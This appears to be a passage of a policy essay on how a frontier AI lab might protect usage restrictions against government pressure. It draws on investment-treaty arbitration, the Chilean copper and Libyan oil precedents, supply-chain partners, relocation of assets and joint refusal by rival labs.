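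Foreign shareholders in a US lab are in a better position if their country has a treaty with the United States that provides for investor-state arbitration. The US–Singapore trade agreement does, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, led Anthropic's February funding round with Coatue (GIC, 2026). Qatar's sovereign fund is also a shareholder, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, but the United States has no investment treaty with Qatar.

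GIC would have trouble proving a loss. The February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, two weeks before the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. TechNode Global reported that the next round, in May, valued it at $965 billion. GIC could argue that the shares would have risen more without the designation, but it could hardly argue that the government had destroyed most of their value. GIC also has different interests from the lab, since a shareholder that mainly wants to protect its money might prefer that the lab drop the red line.

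### Security exceptions

A foreign investor's claim may fail, even over a large loss, if the treaty exempts security measures. The wording of the exemption determines who decides whether it applies. Under the treaty in the Argentine cases, the tribunal could judge whether a measure was necessary. Other treaties exempt any measure that the state "considers necessary" for its essential security. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* describes the version in the EU–Japan trade agreement as partly self-judging, because a tribunal can still ask whether a security interest is at stake.

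The US–Korea agreement gives the tribunal even less discretion. Under a footnote reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Exceptions* (2023), if a state invokes the security exception in an investment case, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". South Korea could therefore defeat the lab's claim over its data center by invoking the exception. A Korean shareholder in a US lab would face the same problem if Washington invoked it. Either government might hesitate to use the exception on an obvious pretext, because the other could do the same to its companies, but the tribunal could not stop it.

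When a treaty gives tribunals more discretion, they can reach different conclusions about the same events. India cited national security when it told Antrix, a state-owned company, to cancel a lease of satellite capacity to another company, Devas. Foreign investors in Devas brought two claims under different treaties. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* reports that one tribunal rejected the security defense, while the other found that security accounted for 60% of the decision to cancel and reduced the damages.

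A government that wants AI for intelligence or weapons would find it much easier than India did to connect the dispute to security. A lab might do better if the ministry ran hospitals or schools, or if the state had punished the lab's commercial business for a refusal unrelated to defense.

### Who could use arbitration

| Possible claimant | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A US lab, against the United States | None in any treaty | Treaties protect only foreign investors |
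| A Singaporean shareholder in a US lab, against the United States | The US–Singapore trade agreement | Proving a loss, and a likely security defense |
| A US lab with a data center in South Korea, against South Korea | The US–Korea trade agreement | South Korea can invoke security, and the tribunal must accept it |
| A US lab with a data center in Britain or Japan, against that state | No US investment treaty, but perhaps one that covers a subsidiary in a third country | The subsidiary must own the data center before a dispute is foreseeable |
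| A lab that sells to a foreign state only over the internet | Doubtful under most treaties | It may count as a trader |
| Any lab whose contract with a foreign state has an arbitration clause | The contract | The state has to agree to the clause |

Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expects that disputes could arise from tech companies supplying AI services to foreign states. For a lab that supplies these services, the contract may be more useful than a treaty. The lab can ask for a tribunal with the power to decide quickly whether a use is forbidden and whether the lab may suspend service. The tribunal could do little to make a foreign ministry stop, but a ruling for the lab would make it much harder for the ministry to claim damages for the suspension. US agencies can agree to binding arbitration only under guidelines they issue after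 consulting the attorney general, and they rarely agree to it.

Arbitration can also make it cheaper for a lab to walk away. In the earlier example, a lab that had sunk 100 into an installation would give up any red line it valued at less than 140. Suppose the lab has a treaty claim for the 100, with a 44% chance of winning and an 80% chance of collecting if it wins, and expects to spend 5 on lawyers. The claim is then worth about 30, so the lab would give up only a red line it valued at less than 110. The 44% is the average for past cases that reached a decision, so it may be too high for a claim that involves national security. The calculation also assumes that the state acted unlawfully. If the state ended the contract as its terms allowed, the lab would probably have no claim.

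### The record of the United States and of AI companies

The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea* (2011) reported that the United States had won every investor-state case against it up to then. Later claims have also failed, including Apotex's. After President Biden revoked the permit for the Keystone XL pipeline in 2021, its Canadian developer, TC Energy, sought more than $15 billion. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the North American Free Trade Agreement had ended before Biden acted. UNCTAD's *United States of America* lists a separate 2023 claim by Alberta's state-owned petroleum marketing commission, which had invested in the pipeline.

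A lab that relies on foreign ownership to bring a treaty claim may lose the claim if it becomes a domestic company before the case ends. Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, sued the United States after a Mississippi jury awarded $500 million against it in a trial that the arbitrators called a disgrace. Loewen still lost in 2003, partly because it had reorganized as a US company in bankruptcy while the case was under way.

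No frontier lab appears to have brought or publicly threatened an investment treaty claim. Lightfoot and colleagues list known technology cases since 2003, and none involves a frontier lab. The closest parallel is probably a claim filed in 2025 by Travizory, a Swiss company that supplied border-control technology to Kenya. The company alleges that Kenya replaced its system without due process or compensation, and the case is pending.

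Security disputes over technology are becoming more common. White & Case describes threatened claims by the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, which Canada ordered to close its business there, and by Wingtech, whose Dutch chip company the Netherlands had put under emergency controls. Tribunals have not decided either dispute. Their reasoning about security in such cases will matter to a lab with operations abroad, although a lab with a red line wants to limit what its customer does, while these companies want access to a market.

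## Operating in several countries and bringing in foreign partners

A company can also discourage a breach by bringing in partners who would lose money from it. A state willing to quarrel with one investor may hesitate if the quarrel also hurts a bank it borrows from, the buyers of its exports or a government whose help it needs. In the earlier example, the state would gain 60 from a breach and lose only 18 in future business, so the company would be safe if its partners were able and willing to cost the state another 42.

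Foreign partners may not be willing to back the company against the government. A lender that wants its money back doesn't much care which side gives way, and it may find the company easier to pressure than the state.

### Kennecott and Anaconda in Chile

The classic case is Kennecott, a US company that owned El Teniente, a huge copper mine in Chile. Theodore Moran's *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973) used it to show how an investor could spread its risk and give the host government more to lose from nationalization. Simpson's *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011) describes Kennecott's arrangement in detail.

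Kennecott's managers in Chile had expected since the 1950s to lose the El Teniente mine. When President Eduardo Frei demanded a share of the copper industry in 1964, the company surprised his negotiators by offering to sell the state 51% of the mine for $80 million. Kennecott then lent the $80 million back to the mine for an expansion, and the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, added $110 million. Kennecott put in no new money and kept a contract to run the mine for at least ten years.

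The company made sure that a nationalization would hurt other people too. The US government's aid agency insured the $80 million, plus interest, against expropriation, although Kennecott had previously valued its whole Chilean business at only $69 million. The Chilean state guaranteed both loans and accepted New York law, so Kennecott could sue it abroad. The mine also signed long-term contracts to sell copper to customers in Europe and Asia, and Kennecott sold the right to collect payment on those contracts for $45 million, two-thirds to European banks and the rest to Japanese institutions. A Kennecott executive said the aim was to make it impossible to expropriate the company "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

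Anaconda, the other big US copper company in Chile, had much more to lose. It had invested $347 million there between 1945 and 1965, compared with Kennecott's $53 million, and earned about two-thirds of its profits there. It kept full ownership of its two main mines until 1969. Then it sold the state 51% of them for about $175 million in government-guaranteed notes, payable over 12 years, according to Fleming's *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations* (1973).

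Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise to nationalize copper, and Congress approved the nationalization unanimously the next year. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, describes how Chile calculated compensation by taking the mines' book value and deducting "excessive profits" going back to 1955. By this method, the El Teniente mine owed Chile $310 million. The US ambassador warned Allende that American taxpayers would have to cover the insured losses. The next day, Allende told his advisers that he would raise the threshold for excessive profits from 10% to 12%, hoping to placate Washington and the companies. Kennecott and Anaconda still received nothing for their main mines.

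The foreign loans fared better. Chile's state copper company took over the mines' debts of about $700 million. The Export-Import Bank held up $21 million in credit for Boeing jets and, according to the collection *Chile*, suggested that new credit might follow once Chile confirmed that it had assumed the copper companies' obligations. Chile also agreed to pay the guaranteed debt to Kennecott. Kennecott's chairman said Chile agreed only after the company took legal action, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Foreign customers had little reason to protest, because the copper kept coming. By Moran's figures, the mines produced 13% more in 1971 than in their best year under the companies.

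When the military overthrew Allende in September 1973, Kennecott had recovered its original stake and Anaconda had recovered nothing. The new government settled with both companies in 1974, though people often leave this out when they summarize the case.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Profits from Chile, as a share of the company's total in the mid-1960s | 13% | 67% |
| What Chile owed for its 51% share | At least $93 million with interest, guaranteed and insured | About $175 million in guaranteed notes |
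| Compensation under Allende's formula for the main mines | None | None |
| 1974 settlement | $68 million of $276 million claimed | $253 million of $325 million claimed |

Edwards does not say whether Kennecott's $68 million included the guaranteed debt. If the debt was separate, the company was due about $161 million in total. The claims were the companies' own figures, and Time's *Nationalization* reported higher loss estimates from them, $365 million from Kennecott and $462 million from Anaconda. Neither company got its mines back, but Fortin, in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta*, judged that Anaconda came close to full satisfaction, while Kennecott got about half of what it had called its minimum.

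Kennecott's strategy therefore protected the part of its investment that it had turned into insured and guaranteed debt. It did little for the shares Kennecott still held and did not keep the company in charge of the mine. Anaconda's recovery resulted more from a coup than from planning. Moran notes that people in Santiago had expected the next president to be a centrist or a conservative, for whom a little more foreign pressure might have mattered. It mattered much less to a president who had campaigned on taking the mines. A lab faces a similar problem once a defense secretary has publicly made "any lawful use" a matter of principle.

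### Insurance from public agencies

Political risk insurance pays an investor if a foreign state seizes its property, and some policies also cover war or a ban on taking money out of the country. The Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency, took over the US program in 1971. The insurance can deter a state as well as compensate the investor, because an insurer that has paid a claim usually takes over the investor's rights against the state. US law required the investor to bear at least 10% of the risk. After the Iranian revolution, OPIC paid the US company Phelps Dodge for its stake in an Iranian firm and received an interest in 90% of the shares. The two then pursued a claim against Iran together before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020). In 1999 OPIC paid more than $200 million over two cancelled power projects in Indonesia, and the Indonesian government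 later agreed to repay it.

Investors may have to fight their insurer to collect on a policy. Revere Copper's claim over Jamaica's bauxite levy succeeded in principle, but the company received only $1.1 million on an insured investment of $64.1 million, according to Multinational Monitor (1978). OPIC also fought Anaconda's claim over Chile in arbitration (*Anaconda Company and Chile Copper Company-Overseas Private Investment Corporation*, 1975). One question was how much control Anaconda needed to have kept after selling 51% of its mines. OPIC lost and challenged the result in court, but District Judge Flannery upheld it.

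The CIA thought the copper companies were in a weak bargaining position because US insurance covered only about a fifth of their investment.

OPIC's successor insures American investments in other countries, so it would not cover a US lab against action by the US government. A foreign shareholder might get a policy from its own government, but that policy would cover the value of its shares. If the lab protected the share price by dropping its red line, the shareholder would have no loss to claim for.

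### Partners in the same supply chain

Kennecott built its network of partners on purpose, but an ordinary business acquires one simply by buying and selling. Johns and Wellhausen (2016), in *Under One Roof*, ask when these partners protect a foreign company. In their model, a government that breaks its contract gains a share σ of the company's value v, plus a political benefit α. A government that keeps the contract gains whatever the company and its partners do for it, such as lobbying in its favor, paying for public services or handing out bribes. If the company's effort is worth e and the partners' effort is worth p, the government keeps the contract when

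e + p ≥ σv + α.

Suppose the company is worth 100, and the government could extract 40 of that and would gain another 10 politically from the breach. The company and its partners then have to offer it at least 50. They don't know exactly how large the political benefit is, so they may offer too little. Each partner would also prefer to let the others contribute. Dividing the same purchases among more suppliers makes the company less safe, because each supplier has less reason to contribute.

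Johns and Wellhausen tested the idea in several ways. They counted 94 arbitration claims that US companies filed against foreign governments between 2002 and 2012. Countries with stronger supply-chain links to the United States faced fewer claims relative to US investment, but the result was only weakly significant. They also surveyed US companies in Russia. Companies that bought less than a quarter of their supplies from Russian firms were considerably more worried about breach than those that bought at least three-quarters there. Having a Russian joint-venture partner made no clear difference, which suggests that a local partner may not be enough. However, only 56 of the 703 people they contacted replied, and the survey measured worries, not breaches.

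Their case study compares two foreign companies in Azerbaijan. BP, which leads the country's oil production, bought from many local firms, and executives there told the researchers that these suppliers formed a protective "roof" over it. Barmek, a Turkish company that ran the capital's power grid, relied instead on its connection to a government minister. After the police arrested the minister in 2005, prosecutors brought 30 criminal cases against Barmek's employees, and the government forced a change of ownership. The power plants that supplied the grid could keep selling to it under a new owner, so they had little reason to defend Barmek.

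Suppliers usually have more at stake than customers, since a large buyer is harder to replace than one of several sellers. A frontier lab spends enormous sums on computing power, so its most likely protectors are the companies that sell it chips and data center capacity. Events in 2026 partly fit this pattern. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers outside defense, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while most defense contractors, which could switch models, kept quiet. But these suppliers are American companies with large government contracts. According to Masnick, Amazon also reported the jailbreak that led to the June order on foreign access.

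### Whose investors react

Wellhausen finds in *The Shield of Nationality* that when a government breaks a contract with a foreign firm, it mostly frightens investors from the firm's home country. They share a government, diplomats and often a treaty with the firm, so they see the breach as a warning. Investors from elsewhere tend to carry on as before. A lab would therefore have less protection than if mistreating it frightened investors in general. When Ukraine closed its casinos in 2009, Russian and Ukrainian owners soon reopened, but the Estonian company Olympic could not. It gave up after 27 days and put its losses at about $28 million. In a related article, Wellhausen (2015) argues that a government has more freedom to break contracts when its foreign investors come from many countries, because it can upset one group and still have the others.

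This is awkward for a US lab that hopes to protect itself from Washington by bringing in shareholders from around the world. A Japanese investor may see a fight between an American company and the American military as a domestic matter. Other American technology companies, including rival labs, are the most likely to take it as a warning.

Kennecott got around this by making sure its Italian and Japanese creditors would lose money directly if the mine failed to deliver. A lab could do the same by selling computing capacity or services to foreign customers in advance. One large partner whose government matters to Washington would probably help more than ten small ones, since it would have a reason to act and a chance of being heard.

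### What a lab could move

Instead of relying on partners, a lab could move some of its business out of the government's reach. The time estimates below are rough.

| Asset | How quickly it could move | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Months to more than a year | A shareholder vote, taxes and security reviews |
| Staff | Weeks for a few people, a year or more for a whole research group | Visas, families and export rules on sharing technology |
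| Model weights | Less than an hour | An export order |
| Computing power | Months to rent, years to build | Shortages of chips and electricity, and export controls on the chips |
| Revenue | Foreign customers are already abroad | An order to cut off foreign access |

Moving the company's legal home abroad has a limited effect. US tax law can still treat the company as American if the same shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. The company must also obey US law in its American offices and data centers. With a foreign parent, it could lose military work too, because the Pentagon examines foreign ownership and influence before it clears a company to handle classified information.

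A model's weights are the easiest asset to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection could copy in under half an hour. The law is a bigger obstacle. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the June 2026 order suggests that the government can restrict particular models at very short notice without such a rule. A lab that rushed its weights abroad during a dispute would also give the government a much better argument that the lab was a security risk.

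Staff are harder to move abroad than files. A US lab can open a research office in London or Tokyo, but under export rules, telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California. Americans who move abroad are still subject to some US laws, and staff with security clearances cannot share classified information with a foreign employer.

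Whether a lab can really move abroad probably depends on computing power. Its model weights are of little use without data centers, and it would need far more data centers to train its next model. A foreign data center would most likely use American-designed chips, which can remain subject to US export rules as they move from country to country. Its operator might well be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which the US government can pressure directly.

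Foreign revenue may protect a US lab less than it appears to. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, although consumer use is not the same as revenue. The Pentagon can't tell a German bank to stop using a model, but the US government can tell an American lab to stop serving that bank, as the June order showed. A copper company became less dependent on its host country by selling more abroad, whereas a US lab that does the same may just have more business that needs Washington's permission.

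In the earlier example, the state could cost the lab 300 in other business, and the lab would give up any red line it valued at less than 440. If the lab moved 100 of that business completely out of the state's reach, this threshold would fall to 340. If an export order could still stop the 100, the threshold would stay at 440. As with treaty claims, the lab would also have to make the move before the dispute began.

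### Offers from abroad, and demands

Some governments saw an opportunity in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited the company to expand there. In April, the press reported that British officials were preparing proposals that included a bigger London office and a second stock listing, and Anthropic announced larger London offices the same month. But the company was expanding abroad before the Pentagon's ultimatum. It had said in September 2025 that it would triple its international workforce, and it had announced offices in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Seoul, Paris and Munich. The new offices gave it more staff and customers abroad, but its headquarters and most of its computing power stayed where they were.

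A government that welcomes a lab will also make demands of it. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Rather than build that access, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. After US officials objected, Britain reportedly dropped the order and then issued a narrower one that covered only British users. Apple had the support of a powerful home government, but a US lab that had moved to London to get away from Washington could hardly count on the same help.

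China shows how far a state can go in controlling companies it regards as its own. Its 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and its intelligence law obliges organizations to assist intelligence work. Moving abroad doesn't necessarily end this control. Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials opened a review in January 2026, reportedly barred two founders from leaving China, and in April ordered the parties to undo the deal. Washington has weaker powers over people and faces more independent courts, but a US lab that tried to leave would have the same difficulty because it built its technology and trained its staff in the US.

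Each new country therefore brings another government that can make threats. Suppose the lab moved the 100 of business to a country whose government now demands a use that the lab would pay 90 to avoid. Refusing would cost the lab 100, so it gives in. The lab can now resist its first government somewhat better, but it has conceded a red line to the second.

A lab can more easily refuse a host government's demands if it keeps its operations in each new country small enough to abandon. But operations that small do little to protect the lab from the US government.

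### Protecting a rule instead of an investment

These cases concern the value of an investment, and none of the outside parties cared what anyone later did with the copper or oil. Kennecott's creditors wanted payment, BP's suppliers wanted orders, and OPIC wanted to avoid a claim.

A red line is different because the lab can usually satisfy its partners by giving it up. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" in February 2026 and the Pentagon had honored the agreement, Anthropic would have protected its investors' money, its cloud suppliers' largest orders and its foreign customers' service. Partners with a lot at stake might have urged it to sign, and such advice carries more weight the more a lab depends on its partners.

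A lab could try to give its partners a stake in the rule itself. It might promise its foreign customers that no government may use its models for mass surveillance, and let them cancel and claim a refund if it relaxes that ban. If those refunds would cost the lab 150, the value below which it would give up a red line would fall from 440 to 290. The promise would be most useful to customers who fear they could be watched themselves.

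The Pentagon could reasonably object to such a promise. It already resents a supplier's veto over its operations, and the promise would give foreign companies financial leverage over the terms on which the US military buys AI. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of supply chain risk, the government could use the refund clause as evidence against the lab.

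## Joint refusal by competing labs

A lab's suppliers and shareholders may care only about their money, but some of its rivals may share its objection to a particular use of AI. If every lab capable of the work refused to do it, the government could not get it done by switching to another lab.

### Why one refusal is weak

Suppose labs A and B offer equally good models, and the government has work that will bring 40 in profit. If only one lab accepts "all lawful uses", it gets all the work. If both accept or both refuse, they share the work equally, but if both refuse, the government has to buy with the red line in place. Each lab would pay 30 to prevent the forbidden use, whichever lab supplies the model.

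| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gains 20, B gains 20 | A loses 30, B gains 10 |
| **A accepts** | A gains 10, B loses 30 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

If B accepts, the forbidden use goes ahead whatever A does. A suffers the harm of 30 either way, so it does better to accept and take half the profit. That would be true even if A put the harm at 3,000. If B refuses, A can prevent the use by also refusing, which gains it 20, while accepting gains it only 10. Each lab does better to refuse if it trusts the other to refuse, and to accept if it doesn't. Two labs with the same principles could both accept because neither trusted the other.

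A conversation might fix that, but not if each lab put the harm at only 15. A would then gain 25 by accepting alone, compared with 20 by refusing alongside B. Both labs would accept and gain 5 each, although each would gain 20 if both refused. To refuse together, they would need an agreement that penalized either lab for accepting.

The example assumes that the labs want to prevent the use. A lab that mainly wants to avoid taking part has a reason to refuse alone, and Anthropic's offers to help the Pentagon switch suppliers suggest this was part of its motive. The example also assumes that the government would rather buy a restricted model than none. If it would instead buy none and cost each lab 50 in other business, joint refusal would leave both labs worse off than signing.

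### Libya and the oil companies

Oil companies tried joint refusal in the early 1970s. Libya's new military government, under Colonel Muammar Qaddafi, wanted more money for its oil. Smaller companies known as independents produced about half of Libya's output. Majors such as Exxon, Shell and BP, which also had huge fields around the Persian Gulf, produced the rest.

Qaddafi put the most pressure on Occidental, an American independent oil company with little production outside Libya, according to *Limited Department of State Role in International Petroleum Negotiations*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Sampson's *Libyan Ultimatum* describes how Libya cut the company's output from 680,000 barrels a day to 500,000 in May and June 1970. In July, Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon for replacement oil at close to cost, but Exxon offered only its normal price for outside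 customers. In September, Occidental agreed to pay 30 cents more a barrel and a higher tax rate.

Libya then demanded similar terms from the others. Shell held out for a few weeks while Libya blocked the company's exports, but gave in after Texaco and Standard Oil of California settled. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* lists the "large and disparate group of companies" in the country among the reasons Libya's threats worked.

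In January 1971 Libya made new demands. It gave Occidental and Hunt, a partnership of three brothers, until January 16 to accept. On January 15, fifteen companies signed a sharing agreement in Washington. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Hunt v. Mobil Oil Corp* (1978) sets out the main terms:

- No company would agree to pay Libya more without the others' consent. A company that settled alone to protect its "vital interests" would lose the agreement's benefits but keep its obligations.
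- If Libya cut one company's production, the others would share the loss in proportion to their own Libyan output.
- The majors would supply the independents with replacement oil from the Persian Gulf at cost, up to 1.5 million barrels a day in 1971 and half that by 1973.
- A major could instead pay ten cents for each barrel it owed.

The independents disliked the cash option because a company short of 100,000 barrels a day might receive $10,000 a day and have nothing to deliver to its customers. The independents accepted it after the majors declared a "present intention" to supply oil.

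The agreement took effect only after the State Department endorsed it and the Justice Department wrote that it had "no present intention" of bringing an antitrust case. The companies' lawyer, John McCloy, monitored their discussions for the Justice Department.

### How far the front held

The companies had also told the oil-exporting countries that they would negotiate only a single settlement with all of them, but they abandoned this position within days. Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted separate talks for the Gulf, and the US government had sent Under Secretary of State John Irwin to the region at the companies' suggestion. Irwin recommended urging the companies to negotiate separately with the Gulf states unless they had good reasons not to (*Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin) to the Department*).

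The independents feared that the majors would sacrifice them in Libya to protect the Gulf. They said they had joined the common front "to save their skins", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the January talks. The companies settled with the Gulf states in February and with Libya in April. Libya's posted price, the official price used to calculate taxes, rose by 76 cents to $3.30. A year earlier, Libya had asked for 40 cents and Exxon had refused to offer more than five cents.

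The sharing agreement lasted longer. In December 1971 Libya nationalized BP's half of the Sarir oil field as a political reprisal against Britain. Other producers gave BP some of their Libyan oil, and the majors began to owe the independents replacement oil. Hunt, which owned the other half of the field, refused to sell BP's former share on Libya's behalf. Libya cut Hunt's exports in the spring of 1972 and later demanded half of Hunt's stake. Hunt refused, and Libya nationalized the whole stake in June 1973.

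Oil executives called the agreement a "form of insurance" that had let Hunt "stand firm", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on a March 1973 meeting. They were asking the government to keep the documents secret, so they had a reason to praise the arrangement. Still, Hunt held out for about 14 months after the first cut to its exports, while Occidental, which had no such support, had given in after about four.

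By then the agreement was becoming expensive for the majors. Kuwait had restricted production and Iraq had nationalized a large field, so the majors were short of the Gulf oil they had promised to supply at cost. In November 1972, Shell announced it would pay cash instead, and the companies raised the payment to 15 cents a barrel. Italy's state oil company, which was outside the agreement, had already given Libya a half share in its concession, and Libya demanded the same from Hunt.

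In August 1973, three independents signed deals with Libya, and Occidental accepted the nationalization of 51% of its business. On September 1, Libya took 51% of the concessions of eight more companies, including Exxon, Shell and Mobil. The members could no longer agree on who owed oil to whom. Their committee produced four different calculations, and Hunt sued in 1974.

### Compensation and monitoring

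Occidental gave in when nobody would replace its oil at a price it could afford, and Hunt resisted when others had promised to replace its oil. The same logic applies to labs A and B. Suppose both refuse, but the government gives all the restricted work to B and takes away other business worth 10 to A. A loses 10, but would make 10 if it accepted "all lawful uses". If B pays A 25 out of its profit of 40, each lab ends up with 15 and A has no reason to give in.

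The compensation has to be large enough, and members have to be able to pay it during a crisis. The oil companies couldn't pay it during a crisis. AI labs probably wouldn't offer enough, because Anthropic put its possible losses in the billions, while its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. Rivals would have to pay a direct competitor far more than they could earn from the work. Promising not to take over the competitor's contract would cost them less, but it wouldn't make up for the customers the competitor lost elsewhere.

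Members also have to know whether the others are keeping their promises. A committee of the oil companies collected production figures every quarter and sent its minutes to every member, but it did not check the companies' reports of how much oil they had promised to customers. In December 1972, Hunt offered to sell its entire stake to Libya, and other members later accused it of fraud for concealing the offer and other facts.

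Labs would find monitoring harder because a clause in a classified contract is harder to see than a tanker leaving port. The labs could publish the clause that contains the red line, or let an outside lawyer with a security clearance inspect every member's contract. The Pentagon would have to agree to either, and it has little reason to help its suppliers check on one another.

### What rivals did in 2026

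Anthropic's rivals gave it some public support in 2026, but the labs had no agreement to refuse the same work. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes", on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Thezvi thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was sincerely trying to calm the dispute but inadvertently undermined Anthropic's position.

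OpenAI's request could have ended Anthropic's punishment, but only on terms Anthropic had largely rejected. Libya had used its settlement with Occidental as a standard for other oil companies, and OpenAI's terms gave the Pentagon a similar standard for other labs. OpenAI would reply that its contract and safety software protected much the same red lines, so it had given up nothing important.

On March 13, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The docket at Clearinghouse records that they filed "in Their Personal Capacities", so the brief did not commit their employers to refuse anything. Four trade associations also supported Anthropic, arguing in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon had turned an ordinary contract dispute into a finding about national security.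 They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

That warning was the closest the industry came to a joint threat, but it was about the punishment, not the two red lines. So a company could agree with the entire brief and still accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon easily found companies that would, and in May it announced deals with eight of them for its classified networks.

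Joint refusal would have had its best chance in late February, when Claude was the only model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. But according to thezvi, xAI had also signed a contract for classified networks, though its model was not yet ready. A pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have faced the same problem from xAI that the oil companies faced from the Italians. The pact might have delayed the Pentagon and left it with a worse model, but probably could not have kept it from getting one.

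### The antitrust obstacle

According to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law barred it from consulting Anthropic about contract terms, so the two companies never discussed them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits and harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and certain group boycotts.

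Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that a good cause would not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would improve the defense of people with a constitutional right to a lawyer. The court still treated the boycott as illegal price fixing.

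A joint ban on mass surveillance would not concern price, so a court would be more likely to weigh its benefits and harms. Comparing terms is less risky than agreeing on them, but a plaintiff could use the conversation as evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's caution was therefore reasonable, even if the law did not clearly forbid the call. Each lab can still adopt the same red line on its own and say so publicly.

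Even a government promise not to sue would not fully protect the labs, because private parties can also bring antitrust claims. The Justice Department had said it did not intend to sue the oil companies, but the Hunts brought their own claims, which took 38 days to try. Judge Edward Weinfeld rejected their argument that one clause unlawfully restricted whom they could sell to.

A larger difficulty is that US labs would be asking the government for permission to resist the government itself, since the Justice Department answers to the same president as the Pentagon. The oil companies had asked Washington for permission to resist Libya. Even in that 1971 case, Washington was friendly to the companies and supported their common front, but then helped to divide it.

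The Defense Production Act has also long allowed the president to approve a voluntary agreement between companies and shield it from antitrust law. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a Senate subcommittee's report on the oil companies, describes how the Truman administration considered using this power for a group of companies to restart Iran's oil exports. Using the Act would have required reports to Congress at least every three months. The Eisenhower administration instead relied on the attorney general's opinion that the plan was lawful. Because the president has to approve the agreement, this route suits safety cooperation that the government wants but is of little use to labs that want to refuse the government's terms.

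### A cartel against an elected government

Joint refusal might be undesirable even if it were legal. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. If every capable lab refused together, the accusation would be accurate. A few executives whom voters cannot remove would decide what the military of an elected government could do. They might also stretch "safety" to cover rules that suited their businesses, such as conditions that a cheaper rival could not meet.

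The oil companies' record supports this suspicion. They had good reason to fear Qaddafi's tactics, but they were also defending low payments to Libya. James Akins, the State Department's oil expert, told several of them in 1970 that Libya's demands were fair, according to Sampson. In 1973 another official, Warren Clark, warned colleagues that the antitrust letters had sanctioned "a strengthening of the international cartel" of seven large oil companies, according to U.S. Department of State records. Clark also worried that senators would accuse the department of helping the big companies deny oil to the small ones.

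A defender of joint refusal can answer that the government already acts as a single powerful buyer. Hegseth ordered the same "any lawful use" language for every AI contract, and the Pentagon can threaten one lab while it negotiates with the next. McCloy made a similar argument for the oil companies, calling it "rather silly" to think they could not confront an organized cartel of states. If the labs refuse, an elected government can still train its own model, use an open-weight one or ask Congress for the power to compel supply.

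This answer is much more convincing for a narrow agreement than for a pact to support any member against any government demand. Labs could publish an agreement that covered one named use, left prices alone, admitted any lab that wanted to join, and lapsed if Congress expressly authorized that use. Elected legislators would then have the last word, although the labs would hold a great deal of power until Congress acted.

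## Public pledges and company charters

A lab can make a public promise without its rivals' consent. If it later breaks the promise, employees may quit, customers may leave and investors may stop believing its executives. The lab can point to these risks when a government asks it to drop a red line.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways national leaders convince each other that they mean what they say. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise and expect voters to punish them for backing down. They face no penalty if they follow through. Leaders sink costs when they spend money in advance, such as on mobilizing troops, and can't recover it whatever they do next.

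A lab makes a red line harder to abandon by publishing it, recruiting staff who care about it and advertising it to customers. It signals its commitment by turning down profitable military work before anyone has threatened the lab.

In the earlier example, where the government could take away 300 in other business, the lab would give up any red line it valued at less than 440. If breaking a public pledge would also cost the lab 80 in lost staff and customers, the threshold falls to 360. If the lab instead gives up the 80 in advance by refusing other work, the threshold stays at 440, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps the red line. The sacrifice may still help by showing the government that the lab cares more about the red line than most companies do, since a government that expects a refusal may not make the threat.

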